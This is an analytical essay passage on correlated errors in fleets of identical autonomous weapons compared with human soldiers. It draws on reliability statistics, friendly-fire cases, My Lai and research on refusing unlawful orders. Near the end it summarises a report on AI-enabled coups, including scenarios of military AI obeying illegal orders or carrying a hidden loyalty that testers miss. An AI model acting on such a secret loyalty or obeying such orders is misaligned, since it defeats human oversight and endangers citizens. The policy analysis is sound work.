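The N² term matters most in large fleets. With 100,000 machines, ordinary scatter has a standard deviation of about 31, while uncertainty about the rate contributes 800. Relative to fleet size, scatter shrinks as the fleet grows, but the uncertainty does not. In Bay and Yearick's terms, ρ equals Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p), so ρ in this example is only 0.0065, which someone measuring the correlation between pairs of machines could easily dismiss.

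Wilson and Hunt (2000), two engineers at an American national laboratory, argued that risk analysts' usual method is too pessimistic when the failure rates of separate components come from the same uncertain distribution. In their view, treating the components as uncorrelated gives a more realistic answer that is still conservative. This may well be true of two pumps whose rates an analyst has taken from the same table, since the pumps can differ in wear and installation. The argument is less convincing for copies of one program, which have equal error rates under the same conditions because the program is the same.

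An unknown error rate is still much less dangerous than a common trigger. In the unlucky case, the 18 errors a month happen on different days and different roads, and after a few weeks the commander can tell that the fleet is worse than the engineers hoped. A common trigger may cause many errors before the commander has time to notice a problem. Both raise the variance, and the formula doesn't show which one is responsible, so a commander also has to ask whether the errors would happen on the same afternoon.

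### Which fleet does more harm

If every error did the same amount of damage and the damage added up, correlation would not change the average damage. Over a long enough period, wrecking ten lorries a month would do as much damage as wrecking a thousand lorries once in a hundred months. Correlation does change the average when damage grows faster or slower than the number of errors.

Insurance offers an example of harm that grows faster than the number of failures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich, who heads cyber insurance at the broker Aon, said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. Insurers pay for ordinary losses out of premiums and reserves, and a thousand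 claims in one week can exhaust both.

An army also has limits of this kind. It can investigate ten mistaken attacks, treat the wounded and compensate the families. After a thousand in one afternoon, hospitals would run out of beds, and an army that had destroyed many of its own vehicles might be unable to hold its line. If the breaking point is 100 errors, a fleet with independent errors will practically never reach it, while the fully correlated fleet has a 1% chance of doing so every month. Scharre is right that a low error rate is little comfort against this kind of harm.

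Sometimes a single error does nearly all the harm. Suppose that two nuclear powers face each other across a border in a crisis, and one wrongful shot would start a war. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of firing wrongly in a month, and their errors are independent, the chance of war that month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. If their errors are fully correlated, the chance is 1%. The correlated fleet is therefore about a hundred times less likely to start a war, although Scharre's argument would imply that it is more dangerous.

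Bay and Yearick prove that any positive correlation, not just an extreme one, lowers the chance of at least one event when the units are interchangeable and their average rate stays the same. Their proof was about right answers from a language model, but it applies equally to wrongful shots. Correlation concentrates the errors in fewer months, so more months have none. The exact figures are less certain. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020), which discusses birth defects in litters of laboratory animals, warns that the beta-binomial tends to underestimate the risk of at least one case. The 53% in the table for ρ = 0.05 may therefore be too low.

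Scharre groups unintended escalation with fratricide and civilian casualties, but the arithmetic suggests treating it separately, because in one scenario he describes, a single machine could start a war. A Harpy cannot come back, so launching it already amounts to a decision to use force. A drone that returns to base could patrol during a tense period before any fighting, and he writes that sending an armed autonomous one on such a patrol would potentially hand over the decision to start hostilities. If a thousand of them patrol, the danger that at least one starts a war comes mainly from their number and their individual error rate, and making their errors independent would increase it.

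The 1% figure is a limited guide for two reasons. It covers only one month, and if the trigger is equally likely each month, a year-long crisis has an 11% chance of encountering it. Governments' responses also depend on the scale of the incident. One destroyed patrol vehicle might lead to an apology and an angry phone call, but simultaneous fire along a whole border would look like an invasion, and the other side would have little time to learn otherwise. Whether one shot is enough to cause escalation depends on how willing each side is to believe it was an accident, and in a severe crisis they may not be willing at all.

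The two fleets' average number of errors also differs if a commander can suspend them. If ten independent errors are spread over a month, a commander who suspends the fleet after the second prevents the other eight. Suspending the correlated fleet after two errors prevents few of the rest if the remaining 998 machines fire in the same minute.

### What testing one copy proves

Identical software is an advantage in testing, because a result for one copy holds for all the others, apart from differences in sensors and internal state. Engineers can therefore split 4,600 trials among 46 copies, 100 each, and get as much evidence as if one copy had completed them all. The 46 copies can also cover more roads and more kinds of weather.

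According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers need to see about 4,600 trials in a row without a failure to have 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing every trial would be 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 1%. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 trials. Engineers have completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

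Trials give a reliable error rate only if they include the situations that the machine will face in service, in the same proportions. Suppose that one vehicle in 10,000 over a year is a lorry carrying pipe, that the machine errs on every such lorry, and that the testers sample the year's traffic perfectly. About 63% of tests with 4,600 trials would not include one of these lorries. Such a test could correctly conclude that the machine errs on fewer than one vehicle in 1,000, averaged over the year. But during the hauling season the lorries might make up one vehicle in fifty on every road, and the fleet would then fail at twenty times the rate that the testers had ruled out.

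The trials also have to be reasonably independent, which is hard to arrange. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that failures cluster because a system moves gradually through its surroundings and may enter a region where it fails and stay there. A hundred vehicles on one road on one sunny morning are closer to one long trial than to a hundred separate ones. If testers ran 46 outings of 100 trials each, and results within an outing had a correlation of 0.05, the 4,600 trials would be equivalent to about 770 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size. That formula strictly applies to the precision of an estimated average, but it gives a rough idea of how much evidence the clustering removes.

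Most corrections improve a program, but a bad one can make it worse by any amount, and testers can be confident that a particular correction is good only after running the program again for a long time. Littlewood and colleagues therefore recommend the cautious course of treating corrected software as a new program and counting only the trials since the last change. Fast updates would have saved lives at Dhahran, but under this rule an army that sends its fleet a new version every month would need thousands of new trials every month to keep its 99% confidence.

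Very rare failures take too long to find by testing, even with many copies. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

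Standards this strict matter for weapons too, because large fleets accumulate hours quickly. If 10,000 machines each run for 1,000 hours a year, a rate of one error per 10 million hours produces about one error a year. Many faults are also very rare. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single machine would almost certainly be scrapped before it showed such a fault. A fleet of 1,000 would show it about once every five years if the machines met the trigger separately, and the first failure would then warn the owner about the other 999.

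## Whether soldiers err independently and catch each other's mistakes

The example of the thousand soldiers on the farm roads assumed that they made their mistakes for separate reasons. It is hard to measure whether real soldiers do, because no two of them see quite the same thing in combat and few record the mistakes they nearly made. The closest measurements come from vision laboratories, which can show the same picture to many people and many programs and count how often two of them both misjudge it.

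### People and networks shown the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave 16 neural networks pictures that ten people had already classified. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. People and networks both make few errors on ordinary photographs, so most of the pictures were altered. Some were line drawings or black silhouettes. Others, called cue-conflict pictures, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

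Two observers who are usually right will agree most of the time by luck, so a simple count of shared errors means little. Geirhos and colleagues corrected for luck with a statistic called κ (kappa), which they use to measure "error consistency":

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each classifies 75% of the pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of them. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or one third. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ more intuitively for two equally accurate observers, as the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement if the rest were independent. When the observers are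 equally accurate, κ also equals the correlation coefficient ρ.

On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ between two people was 0.33. Between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.07, barely above chance. But κ was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the primate visual system. The highest κ for any pair was 0.79, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network on line drawings. Different networks, all trained on the same collection of photographs, therefore made more similar errors than different people did.

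Some of this contrast comes from the method. Two observers with very different accuracy cannot have a high κ, and on silhouettes the people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low scores between people and networks at least partly to such differences in accuracy, and the very high scores between networks to biases in how their answers were decoded. In its own comparison, based on recordings from monkeys' brains, two networks were about as consistent with each other (0.23) as two monkeys (0.22).

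Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger follow-up with 52 networks and 17 kinds of distorted picture, this time calculating the margins of error. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, but most of the differences between one network and the next were too small to trust.

Recent models err more like people. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses a newer set of distorted pictures, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers. Four matched the average consistency between two people, which was 0.49 on this task, and the highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59.

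There is less evidence about people than the number of papers suggests, because Athreya and Malladi reused the answers of the ten people whom Geirhos and colleagues had studied. Scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so some pairs shared few errors and others made nearly the same ones.

Identical machines given the same picture return the same answer, so their κ is 1. In the field it would be somewhat lower, because two cameras rarely capture exactly the same view. People differ more than identical machines, but less than Scharre's remark about human idiosyncrasy implies. If ρ is between 0.33 and 0.49, then even in a very large crowd, the share of people who misjudge a picture varies from picture to picture as much as it would among two or three people who err independently.

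Human variety matters more for near-unanimous errors. Suppose that people and machines both err on a quarter of these difficult pictures. One picture in four then fools every copy of the machine. Under the beta-binomial model, about one picture in 70 would fool more than nine people in ten if ρ is a third, and about one in 20 if ρ is 0.49. These figures depend on the model, but they suggest that near-unanimous error is several times rarer among people than among copies of the machine, though still far from impossible.

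These figures also come from tests in which people saw each picture only briefly. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report an average κ of 0.43 between people across 17 experiments. They raised one network's consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 by blurring the pictures first. They attribute some of the mistakes people share to everyone's eyes and early visual system losing fine detail in a brief glimpse. They note that with longer viewing, people's errors become more erratic, as lapses of attention and slips of the hand start to dominate. A soldier with ten seconds to look may therefore err less like his neighbours than one with a fifth of a second.

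Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 members of the public, who had no time limit, and four AI models whether photographs of the kind used in legal disputes were real or AI-generated. People rejected 36% of the real photographs and accepted 35% of the fakes. The models never rejected a real photograph in 800 judgements, but they accepted most of the fakes, including 94% of those from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another and largely uncorrelated with people's. People also had shared weaknesses, judging more than half of the real receipts to be fake.

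### What soldiers have in common

Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, soldiers in one unit have a common commander and a briefing on what to expect. They have usually learned to recognise vehicles from the same slides, and they may all be using the same model of thermal sight, in which a lorry appears as the same pale blur. Doctrine also gives them a common rule for when to treat an unclear shape as hostile.

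Checks that look independent can also fail together when they rely on the same intelligence. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. Officials then checked the target against databases of protected sites, but these still listed the embassy at its old address, so more checks against the same databases would not have caught the mistake.

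Something similar may happen in forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated, quite strongly on one set of questions about future events. Presumably this is partly because both rely on much the same public information. Telling the models to disagree with people or use different evidence did not reliably remove the correlation.

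Fear makes soldiers' errors more alike, and soldiers can also pick up errors from one another. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 American transport planes flew paratroopers over the Allied beachhead in Sicily. Commanders had tried to warn the anti-aircraft gunners, but not everyone had received the warning, and German bombers had been attacking the fleet. The first planes passed safely. Then one gun opened fire, and soon gunners on ships and on shore were firing at the rest. They shot down 23 planes.

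This incident is probably the best historical counterexample to Scharre's view that large numbers of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Each gunner could take the others' fire as evidence that the planes were German, though most of the others knew no more than he did. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this kind of mistake "correlation neglect", in which a person counts the same evidence twice by treating two linked sources as independent. In its mathematical model, the mistake does more harm the more the sources overlap, and none when they don't overlap. The gunners had to see or hear one another to fail together, but identical machines can do so without communicating.

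### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The Air Force's accident investigation found that several safeguards had failed in the roughly eight minutes between the fighters' first radar contact and the shots.

The fighter pilots' schedule did not list the helicopters, and the pilots believed theirs were the first friendly aircraft in the zone that day. They checked electronically whether the contacts were friendly, but the helicopters were transmitting the code for flights outside the zone. A second system briefly gave the lead pilot a friendly reply, which then disappeared.

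The lead pilot flew past the helicopters in a mountain valley to look at them, moving much faster than they were. They were Black Hawks, but extra fuel tanks on stubby wings made them look more like the Mi-24 "Hind", a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq flew. He called them Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead took it as confirmation, and each pilot destroyed one of them.

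An AWACS radar plane with a crew of 19 was controlling the area. Its crew had been in contact with the helicopters and tracked them earlier in the flight, and friendly identification signals appeared on its screens near where the fighter pilots were reporting contacts. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. The helicopters were still on the first controller's radio frequency, so the fighter pilots could not hear them. An officer on board the AWACS had the authority to call off an attack, but nobody told the fighter pilots that the helicopters might be American.

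Scott Snook, an American army officer, reanalysed the investigation's evidence in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He argued that the pilots had taken an ambiguous shape for what they expected to see. Their ranks then made it harder for them to check each other. The lead pilot, a captain, could assume that his wingman, a lieutenant colonel who outranked him, would correct any mistake, while the wingman was supposed to support the lead. On the AWACS plane, so many people shared responsibility for the helicopters that none of them acted on it.

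Snook also blamed "practical drift", his term for the way the helicopter crews and fighter pilots had each adapted the written procedures to suit their own work over three years of mostly uneventful flying. Each group's habits made sense to its own members, but neither group knew what the other was doing. Drift of this kind creates variety within an organisation, but the variety is of little use for catching errors and can even cause them, as it did when the helicopters and fighters used different codes.

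The two pilots who looked at the helicopters were barely independent observers. They had the same briefing and the same expectation, and the wingman had heard the word "Hind" before he made his pass. The AWACS crew, by contrast, had information that contradicted the pilots. Its failure had more to do with how the crew divided its work than with what people could see.

### The view from USS Sides

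When USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, the frigate USS Sides was less than 20 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. The two ships exchanged tracks over a data link, and Vincennes had labelled the airliner an Iranian F-14 fighter. Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, later said he had judged it not to be a threat because it was climbing, it had not switched on an attack radar, and he did not consider the F-14 very dangerous to ships.

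Carlson did not realise that the aircraft was an airliner. He had accepted the wrong label from Vincennes but reached a better conclusion from the aircraft's behaviour. If the decision had been his, the 290 people aboard would probably have lived. His judgement differed from that of Vincennes in a useful way, even though he had no better information about what the aircraft was.

Men on Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending partly because of the Aegis display, but the Navy's investigation also blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit what they expected. Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had been warned that Iranian aircraft might join in. One officer told the captain that the contact might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged him, but the reports of a descending fighter continued.

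Carlson had only a few minutes, and the captain of Vincennes was senior to him and had tactical control of Carlson's ship. Carlson was astonished to hear that Vincennes intended to fire, but he told himself that the crew of a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team must know something he did not. He later regretted not pressing for another identification. His reasoning seemed sensible, since Aegis was the more advanced system, and it shows how easily someone with a correct minority opinion can defer to a better-equipped majority.

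### What a useful check needs

The value of a check depends on how far the checker's errors differ from the first person's. Suppose a soldier misidentifies 5% of doubtful vehicles as launchers, and an equally skilled colleague has to agree before anyone fires. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify 0.25% of the vehicles. If ρ is a third, as it was for the cue-conflict pictures, both will misidentify about 1.8%. If the colleague repeats the first soldier's answer, the figure stays at 5%.

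The two shootdowns suggest how a useful check differs from a second person's routine approval. The table compares the people who could have stopped each one.

| Possible check | Separate information | Different way of judging | Time | Authority to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second F-15 pilot | Little: he had the same briefing and had heard "Hind" | No | About two minutes after the lead's identification | He could have objected |
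| AWACS crew | Yes: earlier contact and friendly signals on screen | Yes | Up to eight minutes | Yes, but nobody took responsibility |
| Captain of USS Sides | Some: his own radar, but the label came from Vincennes | Yes | A few minutes | No |

A checker's information is separate only if he has not already been told the answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Committees of three people working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that one AI model got wrong. Committees that had first seen a list of up to three of the model's likely answers were right on only 20.6% of them, though their overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison was observational, so the lists may not account for the whole difference. But when the model's top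 answer was wrong and the list included the right one, people seldom chose the right one, even though the list was in random order. A wingman who hears "Hind" before he looks is in a worse position than they were, because he has heard only one answer.

It is easier to give two soldiers separate information than different ways of judging it. If one soldier mistakes pipes on a lorry for a launcher because he has a poor view, a second soldier across the road may catch the mistake by seeing the load from the side. The second view helps less if both soldiers learned that any long load on a flatbed is a launcher. A farmer's son in the same platoon may recognise the pipes from either side. A second copy of a machine can also look from across the road, but it will interpret what it sees in the same way as the first.

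Extra time helps mainly when the checker can use it to find out more. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people were right on 72% of their fastest judgements and 61% of their slowest, presumably because they spent longest on the pictures they could not resolve. Looking at the helicopters for longer might not have helped the F-15 pilots much either. Clearly asking the AWACS crew about friendly helicopters in the area might have helped, and the pilots had time to ask because the Black Hawks posed no immediate danger to them.

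Authority has to include a clear duty to use it. The AWACS crew had the power to intervene and the information to justify it, and adding a twentieth member would probably have made little difference. A single controller who knew that the helicopters were his responsibility might have saved them. Carlson had the opposite problem: he was paying attention and had a sound opinion, but no power to give orders to Vincennes. (Refusing an order is a separate matter, since in neither case did the people who fired believe they were doing wrong.)

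The two shootdowns make human checking look worse than it is. When a controller recognizes friendly aircraft in time to prevent an attack, there is no crash to investigate, and usually nobody writes a book about it. Nobody knows how many mistakes are caught this way for every one that is missed, and an army would need to count them to compare its soldiers with machines.

### Heller's case against the human standard

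In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare these weapons with an idealised person who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on his own judgement. He says decades of psychological research show that people are not like this, especially in dangerous and uncertain situations such as combat. He groups their failings into cognitive biases, physical limits, situational constraints, negative emotions and social biases.

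He concludes from this that, as sensors and AI improve, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. He thinks that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion itself can lead to bad outcomes, so he does not accept that compassion gives soldiers the overall advantage.

The two shootdowns support much of Heller's description. Expectation and stress shaped what experienced crews believed they were seeing, and deference kept others from correcting them. Scharre also acknowledges that people make mistakes that kill civilians and their own side, and that they commit atrocities deliberately. Heller's conclusion is compatible with Scharre's argument, which allows for machines that fail less often than people.

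Heller's evidence is a stronger objection to Scharre's assumption about idiosyncrasy. Systematic failings push many people toward the same mistake, so their errors are correlated. Frightened gunners are all more likely to see an enemy plane, and tired sentries all miss more. An army that has spent a week under air attack may therefore have a much higher ρ than it had in training, and its error rate is also highest then. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the ten volunteers in a quiet laboratory.

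But soldiers who share a bias err together less often than weapons that share a program. The bias might raise each soldier's chance of firing on a pipe lorry from 2% to 10% or even 30%, but most would still hesitate or recognise the load. In Sicily, fear, darkness and the sound of other guns all pushed gunners towards firing, yet most of the transport planes got through, partly because of restraint and partly because of bad aim and luck. Scharre is therefore right that thousands of people would not make precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way, but his broader suggestion that human error stays scattered does not hold.

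Another part of Heller's argument supports Scharre. Heller writes that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people programmed beforehand and decide nothing themselves, so the people who chose the rules made the decision to kill. This is one reason he thinks it makes no moral difference that a machine fires. But who makes the decision matters a good deal for correlation. If the developers make it, a few people decide once for the whole fleet, and they have the same biases as everyone else. Heller would also replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". A certifier can work slowly, in safety and with expert help, which removes many of the failings Heller lists. But if the certifier overlooks the pipe lorries, all thousand machines are affected, while a soldier who overlooks them makes the mistake on only one road.

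## What happens to a flawed or unlawful order

A flawed order can cause great harm even when every soldier sees clearly and every machine works as its developers intended. Suppose headquarters learns that an enemy column will use the northern road at noon and decides to destroy everything on it. A tired staff officer types "southern" instead of "northern", and the southern road is full of refugees.

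In a human force, the order passes through brigade, battalion and company. A battalion officer may ask why the road has changed since the morning briefing. One company commander waits for an answer, and another passes the order on. Some soldiers see mattresses tied to car roofs and hold their fire, while others shoot. People have probably died by the time headquarters corrects the mistake, but several units have not yet acted.

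The fleet receives the same text within a second. Each machine confirms that the message is genuine and complete, and every machine on the southern road opens fire at noon. Developers could add a check that compares the order with the traffic the machine observes, but every copy would have the same check, so most would probably catch or miss the mistake together.

The company commander who waited would have let the enemy column through if the order had named the right road. Most orders are presumably sound, so this kind of hesitation harms an army far more often than it helps.

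### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of C Company attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, expecting to find an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people, according to Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*. The company had suffered dozens of casualties in the preceding campaign, and anger probably contributed to the killings. Machines would not have been angry, so they would have needed an explicit order or a bad rule to do the same.

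The men understood their orders differently. Some later testified that their captain had told them the evening before to kill everyone in the village. Others remembered no such instruction, and he denied giving it. During the attack, Lieutenant William Calley told a soldier named Paul Meadlo to take care of a group of villagers, and Meadlo thought he was supposed to guard them. Calley came back, asked why they were still alive and told Meadlo to kill them, and Meadlo did.

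Most of the men whom Calley ordered to shoot did so, but a few did not. Dennis Conti said he would watch the tree line instead, and James Dursi and Robert Maples refused outright. Calley and others killed the villagers anyway.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot circling above, landed several times to help villagers and argued with Calley face to face. When American soldiers approached a bunker where villagers were hiding, he told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers during the rescue. He reported the killing to his superiors, and the commander of the operation then ordered a halt. Thompson had seen the village from the air, unlike the men on the ground, and he did not answer to Calley.

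The Army covered up the My Lai massacre for more than a year. A court martial eventually convicted Lieutenant William Calley, who had argued that he was following orders. According to *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026), the resulting standard is that a soldier cannot use that defence if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. The American military now teaches its officers to refuse any order to fire on non-combatants, take no prisoners or starve civilians.

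This duty covers only flagrant cases. Carrie Lee, a former professor at the US Army War College, told The War Horse, a military news site, that the bar for disobeying is very high and that a service member's personal view of what is immoral does not count. She was discussing the National Guard troops President Trump deployed in California in 2025, who had little choice but to go while the courts considered whether the order was legal.

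An officer can also question an order without refusing it. Shulkitas wants officers to write to their commander, and copy an inspector general, when they believe a lawful order threatens the constitution. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. Shulkitas calls this "deliberative friction". One officer may see only part of a pattern, but the written record can help somebody with a wider view piece it together. Software could easily reproduce part of this process, since every machine can log its orders and send a copy to an inspector. But somebody would still have to find the order that mattered among thousands of routine ones.

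### What soldiers say and what they do

The best recent figures on refusal come from *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Carpenter and Santoso, 2025), which reports a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty American troops. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% did not know, and 2% declined to comment. When asked to say in their own words what they would refuse to do, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

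Far fewer said they would refuse when asked about a specific order. In one group, 69% said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56% in a group that first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Depending on the crime, between a third and a half of the troops said they would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb the city.

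Thinking about the law for a few minutes beforehand was enough to produce the 13-percentage-point difference. An army can therefore probably raise or lower its soldiers' willingness to refuse through training, and a commander can do so through the wording of a briefing.

Troops risk nothing by telling a survey that they would refuse an unlawful order. Charli Carpenter, who directs the survey, calls it a "murkier question" whether they would disobey in practice, in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The surveys and reports from 2026 do little to settle it. In October the German Marshall Fund's *Survey* of 2,800 Americans, half of them veterans, found that 76% thought it appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order known to be unlawful, but this measures what people want from generals. Raw Story's *'They are scared'* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct.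 Two organisations that help troops apply for discharge as conscientious objectors reported the sharpest rise in decades in troops seeking to leave this way. However, these troops were using a legal procedure, and the organisations could not count those who stayed and obeyed.

In July 1942 a German police major offered to excuse any of the roughly 500 men in his battalion who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. About a dozen accepted. The historian Christopher Browning estimated in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually got out of it. The battalion still killed about 1,500 people. Modern American troops have different training and operate under different law, but the case is a reason not to take "a third to a half" at face value.

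### When an operation needs many hands

Even a low rate of refusal can stop an operation that needs everyone to comply. If each of n people refuses with probability r, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 100 people and a 5% chance of refusal each, that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a third would refuse, the chance that ten people all comply is below 2%.

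At Józefów and My Lai, however, the commanders did not need everyone to obey. Suppose an operation needs 100 people and the commander can call on 120. About six will refuse, leaving 114, and the commander will run short less than once in 100,000 attempts. Even if a third refuse on average, ordering 165 people will produce at least 100 willing ones about 19 times in 20.

The chance that refusals stop the operation also depends on whether people refuse independently. The table shows this chance when each person is 5% likely to refuse. The middle column uses the same beta-binomial model as the earlier calculations of mass failure.

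| What the operation needs | People decide independently (ρ = 0) | Partly alike (ρ = 0.2) | All alike (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 of 100 people | 99.4% | 49% | 5% |
| Any 100 of 120 people | under 0.001% | about 10% | 5% |

Independent refusers are very effective at stopping an order when each of them is essential, but they have almost no effect when the commander has spares. Some correlation helps when there are spares, because it occasionally makes a large group refuse together. A fleet of identical machines belongs in the last column, where the 5% is the chance that the order breaks whatever rule the machines share. If it does, every machine refuses, including the spares. If it doesn't, nobody in the chain below the commander is left to object.

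When soldiers have refused orders, the operation has sometimes stopped and sometimes gone ahead without them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters relied on a KGB special unit, Alpha, to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the plotters had few other units capable of the assault. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors removed him, the army went in under other officers, and a court later sent him to prison.

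Refusal can also spread. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research on soldiers who disobeyed illegal orders found that one person's disobedience, even if indirect, makes it easier for others to disobey too. Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s showed how strong this effect can be. In his standard version, 26 of 40 participants obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, all the way to the maximum voltage. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused first, only 4 of 40 went that far. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued to the maximum.

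Commanders know this and can counter it by punishing the first refuser in public, keeping units apart, or telling everyone the same false story about the people they are to attack. They can also divide an atrocity into supporting tasks. An army therefore has to protect the independence in the table's first column, since a leader planning a crime has good reason to destroy it.

### Forces loyal to one person

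Identical machines could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but that they would no longer need this if AI systems could do all that work and obeyed one person. The report concerns systems far more capable than those of early 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers.

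According to the paper, developers are unlikely to build an openly disloyal army on purpose. In one of its scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the machines carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, someone at the company that makes the AI gives it a secret loyalty that testers fail to find.

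A leader would not need to automate the whole military to seize power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, which also shows how weak a check human soldiers can be. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites seized power by force or the threat of force. Its argument rests mainly on mature democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so these countries have the most to lose from replacing their soldiers.

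The kind of machine also matters. A thousand weapons that can only destroy vehicles could terrorise a capital, but they could not run its ministries or arrest a judge. Whoever gave the order would also need people to refuel and rearm them, at least until robots do these jobs too.

Forethought's main proposals aim to restore this check. Military AI should obey the law and refuse orders to break it. Nobody should control enough machines to stage a coup, so either junior officers should each command a small group, or several senior officials should have to approve any order to a large one. The military should buy from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's machines would not be enough for a coup, and those suppliers should not all use the same company's AI to design their machines. Machines should have a human-controlled off switch that works even if the neural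 network misbehaves. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own country's citizens and leaving any domestic uprising to human troops.

Requiring several officers to approve an operation is a stronger safeguard than dividing the fleet among them. If ten officers each control a hundred machines and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, at least one will refuse about 40% of the time. If only one does, the other 900 machines may still be enough for a coup. If all ten have to approve every large operation, one refusal stops the whole fleet, but the leader can still replace the officer who refuses. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order.

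### Machines built to refuse

Refusal could instead be built into the software. The best-known attempt is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its general-purpose AI model, Claude. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", and asks Claude to see itself as one of those hands and refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

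Such a rule has advantages over the human version. Developers could test it in thousands of simulated coups before deploying a machine, and threats or offers of promotion would have no effect on it. If the rule worked as intended, every machine would have refused the orders at My Lai, where only a few soldiers did.

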